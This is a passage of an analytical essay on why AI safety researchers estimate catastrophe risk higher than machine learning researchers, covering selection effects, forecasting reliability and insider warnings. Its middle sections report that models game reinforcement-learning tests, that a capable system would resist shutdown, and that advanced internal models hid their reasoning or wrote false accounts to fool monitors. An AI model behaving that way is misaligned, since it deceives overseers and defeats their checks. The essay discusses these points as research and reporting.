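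The MIRI commenter's argument is strong for objections that can be stated in a paragraph, because someone has probably stated them already. It is weaker for objections that need years of research, such as a detailed account of how companies and governments would catch and correct a dangerous system in practice. A field with few sceptics would have too little of that research.

Sempere objected mainly to people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe within their lifetimes at 70%, 80% or higher. His own estimate for 2070 was about 10%, which is no lower than the medians from the machine learning surveys. A commenter who worked at 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism careers organisation, said they had already made a similar correction. They found the arguments of worried experts fairly persuasive, but lowered the resulting estimate to near 5% because of concerns like Sempere's.

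Examples can be chosen selectively too. In *Epistemics part 2 examples*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that effective altruists sometimes make their case with striking examples of small changes that would bring enormous benefits, and that examining the examples closely often undermines the argument. Even an accurate example can mislead if someone picked it from many because it was the most impressive. His criticism covers effective altruist causes in general. According to *Podcast interview with David Thorstad on existential risk*, he has also argued that existential catastrophe from any source is much less likely than many effective altruists believe.

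### Long chains of imprecise reasoning

Selection distorts estimates most where evidence rarely corrects mistakes, and Sempere thinks this is true of the arguments for AI catastrophe. Many of them date from the 2000s, when people imagined something like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfectly rational agent, or a much more powerful version of Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules. Such a machine might well have alien values, aim to dominate the world and hide its plans until it could carry them out. Sempere is unsure which of these worries apply to systems built with deep learning, the method behind today's AI. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful machine would be dangerous, but doubts that we can infer much from this about the next few decades.

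He draws a comparison with the land value tax. The supply of land is fixed, so taxing it should not discourage anyone from producing more, and this reasoning has persuaded many people. But someone has to measure what the land is worth without the buildings on it, and that can reintroduce inefficiency. Each step of the argument looked sound, but it relied on a concept that did not quite fit the world.

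Small errors at each step of an argument also multiply. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability of all six is 26%. If each has a 60% chance, it is 5%. Two careful people who gave these estimates would differ by only 20 points on each step, but they would end up about as far apart as the safety leaders and the machine learning authors, and no single step would seem to explain the gap.

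Zhang quotes a consultant who had made errors of this sort without noticing. In the 1990s a start-up paid the consultant well to study how cost-effective its new medical device was. When he reread the published article about ten years later, he saw that he had shaded almost every choice and estimate slightly in the device's favour. Peer reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable. This is motivated reasoning, in which people put more effort into finding support for what they would like to be true. Zhang thinks it is especially likely when people have strong ideological reasons to expect a particular answer, seldom find out whether they were right, and have little contact with respected outsiders who disagree. He thinks all three conditions apply to effective altruism, but grants that he left out features in its favour, such as its open and vigorous debate.

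Zhang also suggests a way to detect motivated reasoning. Motivated mistakes lean towards the conclusion an organisation wants, rather than falling on both sides of the truth as honest ones should, so careful reanalysis should usually make its work look less impressive. The cases he collected fit that pattern. For example, a researcher from a major funder followed up with some of the people whose careers 80,000 Hours had counted as changed for the better, and several gave the organisation much less credit than it had claimed. But Zhang did not examine a representative sample, and says only that his evidence is consistent with widespread motivated reasoning. His examples also mostly concern how much good organisations do, so they make similar errors in AI risk estimates more plausible but don't show that those errors exist.

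Some defenders of high estimates answer that disaster could come by many routes, so multiplying the steps of a single route gives too low a figure. Sempere is not convinced, but would give some weight to both approaches. The commenter from MIRI argued that deep learning had increased the danger, because it produces systems whose workings nobody understands and gives their makers few ways to control what happens inside them. If that is right, replacing the old concepts with better ones would raise the estimates. Imprecise concepts are a reason to be less confident, but not in themselves a reason to favour a low estimate.

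Sempere also had doubts about timing. He gave about a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, while the machine learning authors gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047.

### When the origin of a belief matters

The main reply to the self-selection view is that it commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. A woman may become an earthquake engineer because earthquakes frightened her as a child, and still be right that a bridge is unsafe. The reply is correct as a point about truth, because the sorting model doesn't make an AI catastrophe any less likely.

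Where a belief came from can still matter to someone who wants to use it as evidence. A thermometer stuck at 25 degrees is sometimes right, but nobody can learn the temperature from it, because it would show 25 degrees in any weather. Similarly, if a person would have held a belief whether or not it was true, her holding it is no evidence for others, though the belief may still be true.

If the sorting model is right, the population's spread of opinion and the entry threshold determine the safety field's median estimate, which is 25% whether the real danger is large or tiny. The median would change if the population's estimates changed, so it carries whatever information those estimates contain. But an outsider who already knows how opinion is spread in the population and how people sort themselves learns nothing more about the danger from the field's median. The median deserves extra weight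 only to the extent that safety researchers know things that other people don't.

The test also has to be applied to individuals, because two researchers with the same estimate may differ in whether evidence shaped it. One may have been convinced by a novel at sixteen and have explained away every development since. Another may have started at 3%, decided in advance which experimental results would worry her, and raised her estimate when she saw them. Only the second would probably have a different estimate if the facts were different. In *Against doom and pause AI*, the blogger segyges writes that believers in inevitable doom seem not to have changed any of their opinions as AI changed. That would be a serious failing if it were true of the whole field, but segyges is criticizing people who are nearly certain of disaster, and most safety leaders are far from certain. Checking this criticism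 would require following the same people over time, which the safety surveys of 2020, 2021 and 2026 did not do.

Arguments and experiments differ from headcounts because other people can check them. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and if a laboratory can reproduce an experiment in which an AI system deceives its users, its designer's career plans don't matter. Someone who can judge such evidence directly has little need to ask why safety researchers believe what they do. She still has to ask what evidence never reached her. That question doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because weighing half of the evidence carefully can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Sempere therefore lets strong evidence, such as experimental results and mathematical proofs, change his mind as usual, but gives much less weight to loose arguments from people who have mainly looked for one kind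 of argument.

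## The case that the high estimates reflect evidence

Defenders of the high estimates can accept most of the sorting model. People do join the safety field because they already think AI is dangerous. But if the arguments for danger are good, the people who understand them will be the ones who change careers, and the field will also fill with believers.

If 1,000 engineers read the plans for a new dam, and those who think they have found a dangerous flaw volunteer to fix it, all the volunteers will believe in the flaw whether or not it exists. Their agreement therefore isn't evidence that the flaw exists. The number of volunteers is more useful, because a handful of engineers will misread sound plans, but several hundred seeing a flaw is probably reason to worry. AI looks more like the second case. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of machine learning authors,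 depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A whole profession can share a mistake, but a worry this common is not confined to a small, self-selected group.

The core argument for the risk is that people might permanently lose control of AI systems that could out-plan and out-hack their supervisors. Several companies are trying to build AI that is better than people at almost everything, and they may succeed soon. They train their systems partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for passing tests, and a system can often earn the reward by gaming the test instead of doing the work. The more capable the system becomes, the harder it is for people to tell whether it did the work or gamed the test. A very capable system that had picked up an aim its makers did not intend would have reason to stop people from switching it off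 and to gather money and computing power, because these help with almost any aim. A company that sees the danger may still continue because it expects its rivals to do so.

### How much evidence the gap requires

The machine learning authors' median of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and the safety leaders' 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio that takes someone from the first to the second is:

(1/3) ÷ (1/19) = 19/3 ≈ 6.3

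Something that happens in 95% of the worlds headed for catastrophe and 15% of the safe ones would be evidence of that strength. Doctors often work with stronger evidence. A test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people has a likelihood ratio of 9.

The evidence can also come in small pieces. An observation that turns up in 74% of doomed worlds and 40% of safe ones has a likelihood ratio of 1.85. Three independent observations of that strength multiply to 6.3, which is enough to move someone from 5% to 25%. No single result would have to be shocking, and a researcher who kept up with the field for a few years could easily come across three. But the results have to be independent. If three experiments all reveal the same fault in the same training method, the second and third add very little, and someone who started at 5% should end up near 9%.

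AI experts' forecasts suggest that how far AI progresses by 2030 could alone account for most of the required ratio. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. Experts estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The odds in the rapid scenario are 5.4 times those in the slow one.

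A real person's risk estimate would rise by less than that on learning that progress will be rapid, because few people start out certain that it will be slow. An expert who thought rapid and slow progress equally likely would start at 6%, and the news would multiply her odds by about 1.7. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert's estimate was 10%, well below the safety leaders' 25%, although the leaders' question also covered disempowerment without mass death. Among the leaders, the expected date of AGI accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Faster expected progress may explain part of the gap, but safety researchers would need other evidence to justify the rest.

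### Worried people missing from the comparison groups

If worried researchers have left machine learning, their departure would explain part of the gap between risk estimates in that field and those of safety researchers. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has a reason not to help build it. Some people in the safety community have urged worried researchers to stay out of such work, while others have warned that this would leave AI research to people who see no danger.

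Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of extinction. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. A later survey of machine learning researchers would probably miss him, and a survey of safety researchers might too.

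The size of this reverse filter depends on how many such people there are. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as governance and advocacy. A commenter noticed that the analysis had revised its figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the new total might be 50–100% too low. Using a looser definition, 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at the big companies and universities (cited in *Safety Research & Resources*).

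For comparison, Grace and colleagues had working email addresses for 18,459 machine learning authors in 2023. Adding every safety worker back to that group, and assuming they are all more worried than the typical author, gives a rough upper limit on the filter's effect. The table below uses the 5% median from the 100-year wording and the same spread of opinion as the sorting model's main case.

| People returned to machine learning | New median | Likelihood ratio still needed to reach 25% |
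|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6.3 |
| 600 (technical safety researchers) | 5.4% | 5.8 |
| 1,100 (the whole field) | 5.8% | 5.5 |
| 2,200 (the whole field, if the count is half the true size) | 6.6% | 4.7 |
| 5,000 (a generous reading of "several thousand") | 9.5% | 3.2 |

All of these figures exaggerate the effect, because the safety field was smaller in 2023, many governance staff would never have written machine learning papers, and many technical safety researchers publish at the surveyed conferences and so were already in the surveyed group. The last row is especially exaggerated, because the looser count includes people who already work in universities and at the big companies.

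The table leaves out people like Coxon who join neither group, and students who never enter machine learning because it alarms them. But the reverse filter could explain the whole gap only if about 12,000 people with estimates above 25% were missing, nearly 11 times the 2025 count of the safety field. Most worried researchers seem to have stayed where they were. If the people who did not answer the 2023 survey resembled those who did, about 7,500 of the authors on the mailing list would have given at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The safety field could have employed only a small part of them.

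Forecasters may be selected in a similar way, since those who become worried about AI may leave to work on it. A few departures could matter more here because forecasting panels are small. If the 10 most worried members left a panel of 50 with a median of 5% and the same spread of opinion, the median of the remaining 40 would fall to about 3%. That is a noticeable drop, but many more members would have to leave to explain a severalfold gap in the odds.

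### What staff at the AI companies have seen

If missing people explain little of the gap, it matters more whether safety researchers know things that others don't. Some of what they know is public but little read. Anyone can study the experiments in which AI systems deceive their users, but only about one in ten of the machine learning authors surveyed in 2023 had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Public evidence can explain a difference between the two groups' estimates as well as secret evidence can, if most of the comparison group has never looked at it.

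Staff at the leading companies also have information that the public lacks. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely.

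Her sources also said that a safeguard was failing. Researchers have relied on making models write out their reasoning, so that a monitor can catch a dangerous plan before the model acts on it. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false account that would satisfy the monitor. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

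Someone who has watched this happen has better evidence than someone who has only used the public versions. How much better depends on how often it would also happen in a safe world. Companies would very probably have trouble controlling their strongest models before a catastrophe, but in a safe world they might also have this trouble for a few years and then fix it. If the chance of such trouble is 95% in a world headed for catastrophe and 50% in a safe one, the likelihood ratio is 1.9, which raises a 5% risk estimate to about 9%. The ratio would reach the full 6.3 only if such trouble occurred in just 15% of safe worlds, which seems too few for a new technology that companies are developing in a hurry.

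Evidence that the problem resists every attempt to fix it would count for more, because that is much less likely in a safe world. Mills found that insiders disagreed about this. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. They may have worked on different models, but access to unreleased systems evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Coxon saw a similar difference between the two companies. He thought that Anthropic understood what superintelligence could do and was racing towards it anyway, whereas many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. Both companies have very powerful models, so if he is right, something besides access to them must explain the difference. Selection is an obvious candidate,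 because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over what they saw as too little attention to safety.

The older estimates also predate the secrets, so the secrets can't explain them. Safety researchers gave medians of 10% to 30% in the polls of 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the safety leaders answered in February 2026, nine months before Mills's article. Unreleased models may justify high estimates today, but most people who hold such estimates formed them on other grounds. Much of what insiders saw first also became public within months, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

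### Warnings against interest and changes of mind

Selection by prior belief cannot easily explain why someone who spent decades building AI came to fear it. People who enter machine learning have usually expected it to do good, or at least no great harm, so selection into that field should favour low estimates.

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the work that made modern neural networks possible. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but in May 2023 he told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought so. He also said that part of him regretted his life's work. He left Google that year to speak freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, also decided in 2023 that human-level AI could be much closer than he had believed. He signed an open letter calling for a six-month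 pause in training the most powerful systems, turned his research towards safety, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit safety organisation.

Both men had professional reasons to believe that their work was good for the world, and neither needed a job in AI safety. They said they changed their minds because language models had progressed unexpectedly fast. This is a learning effect, and the sorting model assumed there was none. But their changes of mind are not independent evidence, because they are long-standing colleagues who reacted to the same systems in the same few months.

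In autumn 2026 the warnings came from inside the companies. In his resignation post, which Maxwell quotes, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that the people building the technology sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from existing models low. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

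Others spoke in similar terms. Days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In July more than 1,300 AI workers had signed a letter urging the US government to develop measures to deliberately slow the most autonomous systems. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, spoke as a private citizen to Dwarkesh Patel in November. He said in the interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down.

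On their face, these statements run against the speakers' interests, and Coxon gave up his job. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, describes Anthropic at the time as a $965 billion company approaching what could be the largest stock market flotation ever. An employee who tells the public that the company's future products might kill everyone, and that it has no plan to prevent this, does not obviously help it sell shares.

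However, AI companies may also benefit from warning about risk. Newton notes that critics can reasonably accuse them of using warnings for marketing, to shift blame or to shape regulation in their favour. He also thinks that the sense of doom at Anthropic attracts talented people and gives them a purpose. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies often pay lobbyists to work against what the companies say in public, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. This is a good reason to discount what companies say about wanting to slow down, but a weaker reason to discount the warnings of a researcher who resigns.

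Few of the 2026 statements came from people newly convinced of the risk. Newton quotes Hubinger giving the same kind of warning in a 2022 talk, before Anthropic had released a model, so his view cannot have originated with the events of 2026 or the unreleased models. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) calls Christiano a longstanding believer in the risk. Christiano did change his mind about timing, telling Patel that a hypothetical risk at some point in the future had become a severe one over the next 6 to 12 months. It is unclear what Coxon believed when he entered the industry, and he may have chosen Anthropic because he was already worried.

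A warning that goes against the speaker's own interests is mainly evidence that he means it. This is strong evidence against the idea that safety researchers inflate their estimates for gain, but a sincere person can still be wrong. The estimates are also less exact than they sound. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Hubinger's "more than 10%" therefore indicates that he takes extinction very seriously, but it hardly helps anyone choose between the machine learning authors' average of about 14% for the next century and the safety leaders' 25%.

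### People who became less worried

Stories about researchers changing their minds are also subject to selection. Coxon's post drew 159 million views and Hubinger's reply drew 41 million. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed. A researcher who resigned from a safety team because she had come to think the danger was small would probably get little attention.

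This can make balanced changes of opinion look one-sided. Suppose that in one year 20 well-known researchers become more worried and 20 become less worried, and that journalists cover ten from the first group and one from the second. The public will hear about ten times as many researchers becoming more worried as becoming less worried, although overall opinion has not changed.

Some people have become less worried. In 2021, Alex Turner published theorems about why optimal decision-makers tend to seek power, which others took as support for the core argument. In 2024, while working on safety at Google DeepMind, he wrote that many of the arguments for extinction risk from AI were wrong. The 80,000 Hours employee who lowered an estimate to near 5% because of concerns like Sempere's is a milder case. Both kept working in or near the field, so people who become less worried do not always leave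 it. But both wrote about their reasons where safety researchers would read them, and people who quietly took other jobs are much harder to find.

Hinton himself may also have become less worried. *What Are the Odds?* (2026), an anonymous newsletter, describes him as lowering his estimate from roughly 50% to between 10% and 20%. The first number was for AI "taking over" and the second for a catastrophe caused by AI within 30 years, so he may have been answering two different questions. If he did become less worried, few people noticed, and his departure from Google remains the best-known example of someone changing their mind about AI.

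People can also hide their fear of AI. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but admit in private that they are afraid. Several of Mills's sources had nearly the opposite impression, that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Neither account gives the number of people who hide high estimates or the number who hide low ones.

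A fairer test would start with a list of people drawn up before anyone knew how their views would change. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are close to such a list, since the jury chose them for their work on neural networks, not their opinions about extinction. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, while LeCun publicly rejected the idea that AI could cause extinction. Two out of three is striking for people who had spent their careers building the technology, but three people are far too few to estimate what share of the profession would become alarmed.

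## The case that neither group's numbers carry much weight

Some people doubt that anyone knows how to estimate the chance of human extinction. Asking whether safety researchers or machine learning researchers are biased assumes that one of the two groups does. Both groups have learned about AI by working on it, but neither has practice estimating the probability of an event that has never happened.

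This view drew new attention in September 2026, after Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". Shendruk's article also shows how imprecisely people repeat these estimates, because a few lines after quoting Hubinger, she changes his "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

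Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor made the fullest version of the argument two years earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past cases, by deducing the number from a theory, or by offering her own judgement and asking people to trust her record. They argue that all three fail here. They object to using these numbers in public policy, but accept that probabilities for one-off events can make sense in principle.

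### No past cases and no accepted theory

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of crashing from the crash rate of similar drivers in the past. Those drivers are the reference class. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, but forecasters can find one even for unusual political events. Although no country had left the eurozone by 2015, forecasters could look at failed negotiations or at countries that had pulled out of international agreements.

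People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether companies will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few to show a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low risk, but only from today's technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

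A good theory can make up for missing cases. No one has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rate of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Because asteroids follow known physics, researchers can combine these findings to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it. Some researchers estimate the computing power AGI will need by comparing it with the human brain, but that comparison is shaky, and even if the estimate were correct, we still wouldn't know whether humans would stay in control.

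Some researchers have tried to model the whole risk. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) sorts the ways humanity might survive into types and uses them to produce rough estimates of p(doom). In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, below the range of 7% to 35% used by the contest it was entered in. Bates argues that averages mislead when a model's inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If nine out of ten equally plausible versions of a model give a risk of 1% and the tenth gives 60%, the median is 1% but the mean is 6.9%. But someone who has to decide what to do should use the mean, because the tenth version might be the true one. Models like these make the reasoning easier to check, but their inputs are still people's judgements.

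A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different problem: it isn't clear what forecasters are assuming people will do. Forecasters can leave human action out of an asteroid estimate, and they can make a climate forecast on the assumption that nobody tries to cut emissions. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of product development. Two researchers could agree on every technical question and still give different numbers because one expects governments to step in and the other doesn't.

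### Why a forecasting record would not settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster who can't show her reasoning about a small risk, because ordinary scoring can't detect someone who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster comes out ahead under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, another standard rule, it would take around a trillion.

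These figures make the problem look worse than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor have the two people forecast different events, most of which are not rare, so luck hides the small difference in their skill. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts are enough to detect the difference. If every event also has a true probability below 1%, the number falls to roughly 1,100. Gross exaggeration can be detected with even fewer. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three of them to happen. If none does, either her estimates are too high or she had bad luck that had only a 5% chance of occurring.

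A long enough list of rare events could expose a forecaster who overestimates them, but the events would have to resemble the loss of control over a superintelligent machine, and no one can write such a list. A good record on coups and floods shows only skill at forecasting those events. This part of the argument therefore depends on the lack of a reference class, and adds less to that point than the figure of a hundred million suggests.

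The scoring rule may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster who is unsure between, say, 0.01% and 1% has reason to report something near the top of her range.

The machine learning authors have no known forecasting record, even on ordinary questions. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI but, as far as they know, not unusually good at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor would sooner trust superforecasters, if they had to trust someone. In a months-long tournament in late 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor take this spread as a sign that the forecasters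 were guessing. Whatever the true probability is, the spread does prove that most of them were far from it, but a few could still have had good reasons for their answers.

### Answers that change with the question

The 2023 survey of machine learning authors gives more direct evidence that people are guessing. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

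The two questions differed in small ways. The one about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The one about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, and thinking through examples may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have estimated when businesses would adopt the machines, although the question was explicitly about feasibility alone. Grace and colleagues don't know which of these explains the 69-year gap, and none of them seems large enough to account for it.

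A second comparison is cleaner, because only the format of the answer changed. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years. Someone with a settled forecast should give consistent answers in either format. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away among respondents who named years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities, and the 2047 date combines the two sets of answers.

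When Grace and colleagues cleaned the data, they found that 196 people, about 7% of respondents, had contradicted themselves by rating an event less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one.

Wording affects estimates of extinction as well as timing. The control wording drew a median twice as high as the general wording, even though the general wording covers more. The most extreme example comes from a 2023 study of college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament. The graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage. The median fell to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect could apply to their respondents to some degree, though technical training might reduce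 it.

About half of machine learning researchers give at least a 10% chance of disaster on some survey questions, yet most of the field carries on as if nothing were wrong. One explanation, which people in the effective altruism movement have suggested, is that many of these researchers had no probability of extinction in mind until they took a survey. A researcher who distrusts abstract arguments without data behind them may never have treated extinction as a real possibility. She will give a number if asked, but it is weak evidence of what she believed before the survey.

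Other findings fit this account. Few respondents had thought a great deal about the subject. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, 87% said that the benefits were greater or that the two balanced, and 9% said that the risks were greater. Someone who had seriously concluded that AI had a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity would have to expect enormous benefits to say that they matched or outweighed the risks. On the other hand, the medians for extinction did not change between 2022 and 2023, which random typing would not produce, though the same question may simply prompt the same guess.

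Many safety researchers, by contrast, have thought about their risk estimates for years and argued over them with colleagues. That makes the estimates more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

Framing effects distort each group's estimates more than they distort the gap between the groups. If a wording doubles everyone's odds, it doesn't affect a comparison between two groups that both answered it. But most comparisons of safety researchers with machine learning researchers use a different wording for each group. The estimate rises from 5% with the general wording to 10% with the control wording, which roughly doubles the odds. That change is as large as the smallest estimate of the gap and about a third of the largest.

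### Why decisions still imply a probability

A decision made under uncertainty implies a judgment about probability, even when nobody gives a number. Suppose a flood barrier costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage. A council that declines to estimate the chance of a flood, and builds nothing, has acted as if the chance were below 1%. Governments deciding whether to restrict AI are in the same position, except that the costs and benefits are much harder to estimate.

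*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends explicit numbers against Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, thinks probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful to policymakers. According to a forum summary of the essay, numbers help track whose predictions about AI keep coming true, and they can be used alongside scenario planning. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), went further and accused the pair of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. That charge is unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person can assign a probability to a unique event but deny that anyone has given good enough reasons for a particular one.

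Rough numbers can be enough for some decisions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is far too uncertain about AI extinction to argue for any position on it, but he joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is possible only if the total risk is at least 0.1%. If it were 0.01%, removing all of it would save about 800,000. Gowers doesn't need to know whether the safety leaders' 25% or the machine learning authors' 5% is closer to the truth, but he does need to think that 0.01% is probably too low.

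Narayanan and Kapoor also make implicit estimates. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than they would accept for that label, which puts their threshold near 0.015%. They also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter asked how they could know this if forecasts in the area are so unreliable. The essay contains no good answer, only their promise to argue the point later.

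Their advice to governments is to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This rules out every expensive policy that helps only if the danger is real, so the advice is less neutral than it sounds. The council considering a flood barrier would never build it under this rule, however likely the flood. For expensive precautions, the rule gives the same result as assuming that the risk is close to zero.

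They have a better defence in political philosophy. They argue that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the numbers behind them. For the same reason, they discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why forecasters might underestimate it. A person could accept this principle and still have a p(doom) of 10%. The principle concerns what a government may do with a disputed estimate, and it doesn't help a student choosing a career or a reader who wants to know how much danger there is.

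Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the argument. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity rather than a new species. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, the essay repeats that AI risk probabilities lack meaningful foundations. Their May 2026 piece, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted but argues that it needs stronger justification than action against demonstrated harms. They prefer investing in resilience, such as better-defended hospitals and power grids and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

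Their emphasis has changed, though. In November 2026 they founded a research organisation with a colleague. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced it, says they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, to get early warning of its effects. They still give no probability of catastrophe.

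### Ignorance is not the same as low risk

The reply about decisions doesn't answer the objection to treating p(doom) as a measurement, because someone may have to act on an estimate without any good way to tell whether 5% or 25% is nearer the truth. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests showing how little evidence supports a number by dividing an expert's view into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance.

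Two experts who both answer 25% may mean very different things. One might assign 25% to catastrophe, 75% to safety and nothing to ignorance. The other might assign 0.1% to catastrophe, 0.3% to safety and 99.6% to ignorance. The ratio of catastrophe to safety is one to three in both cases, so both report 25%, but the second expert has almost no evidence, and a single good experiment could change her answer completely. Lohn recommends that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is on each side. They would still have to make a decision when the evidence is very weak, and his method doesn't cover how to do that.

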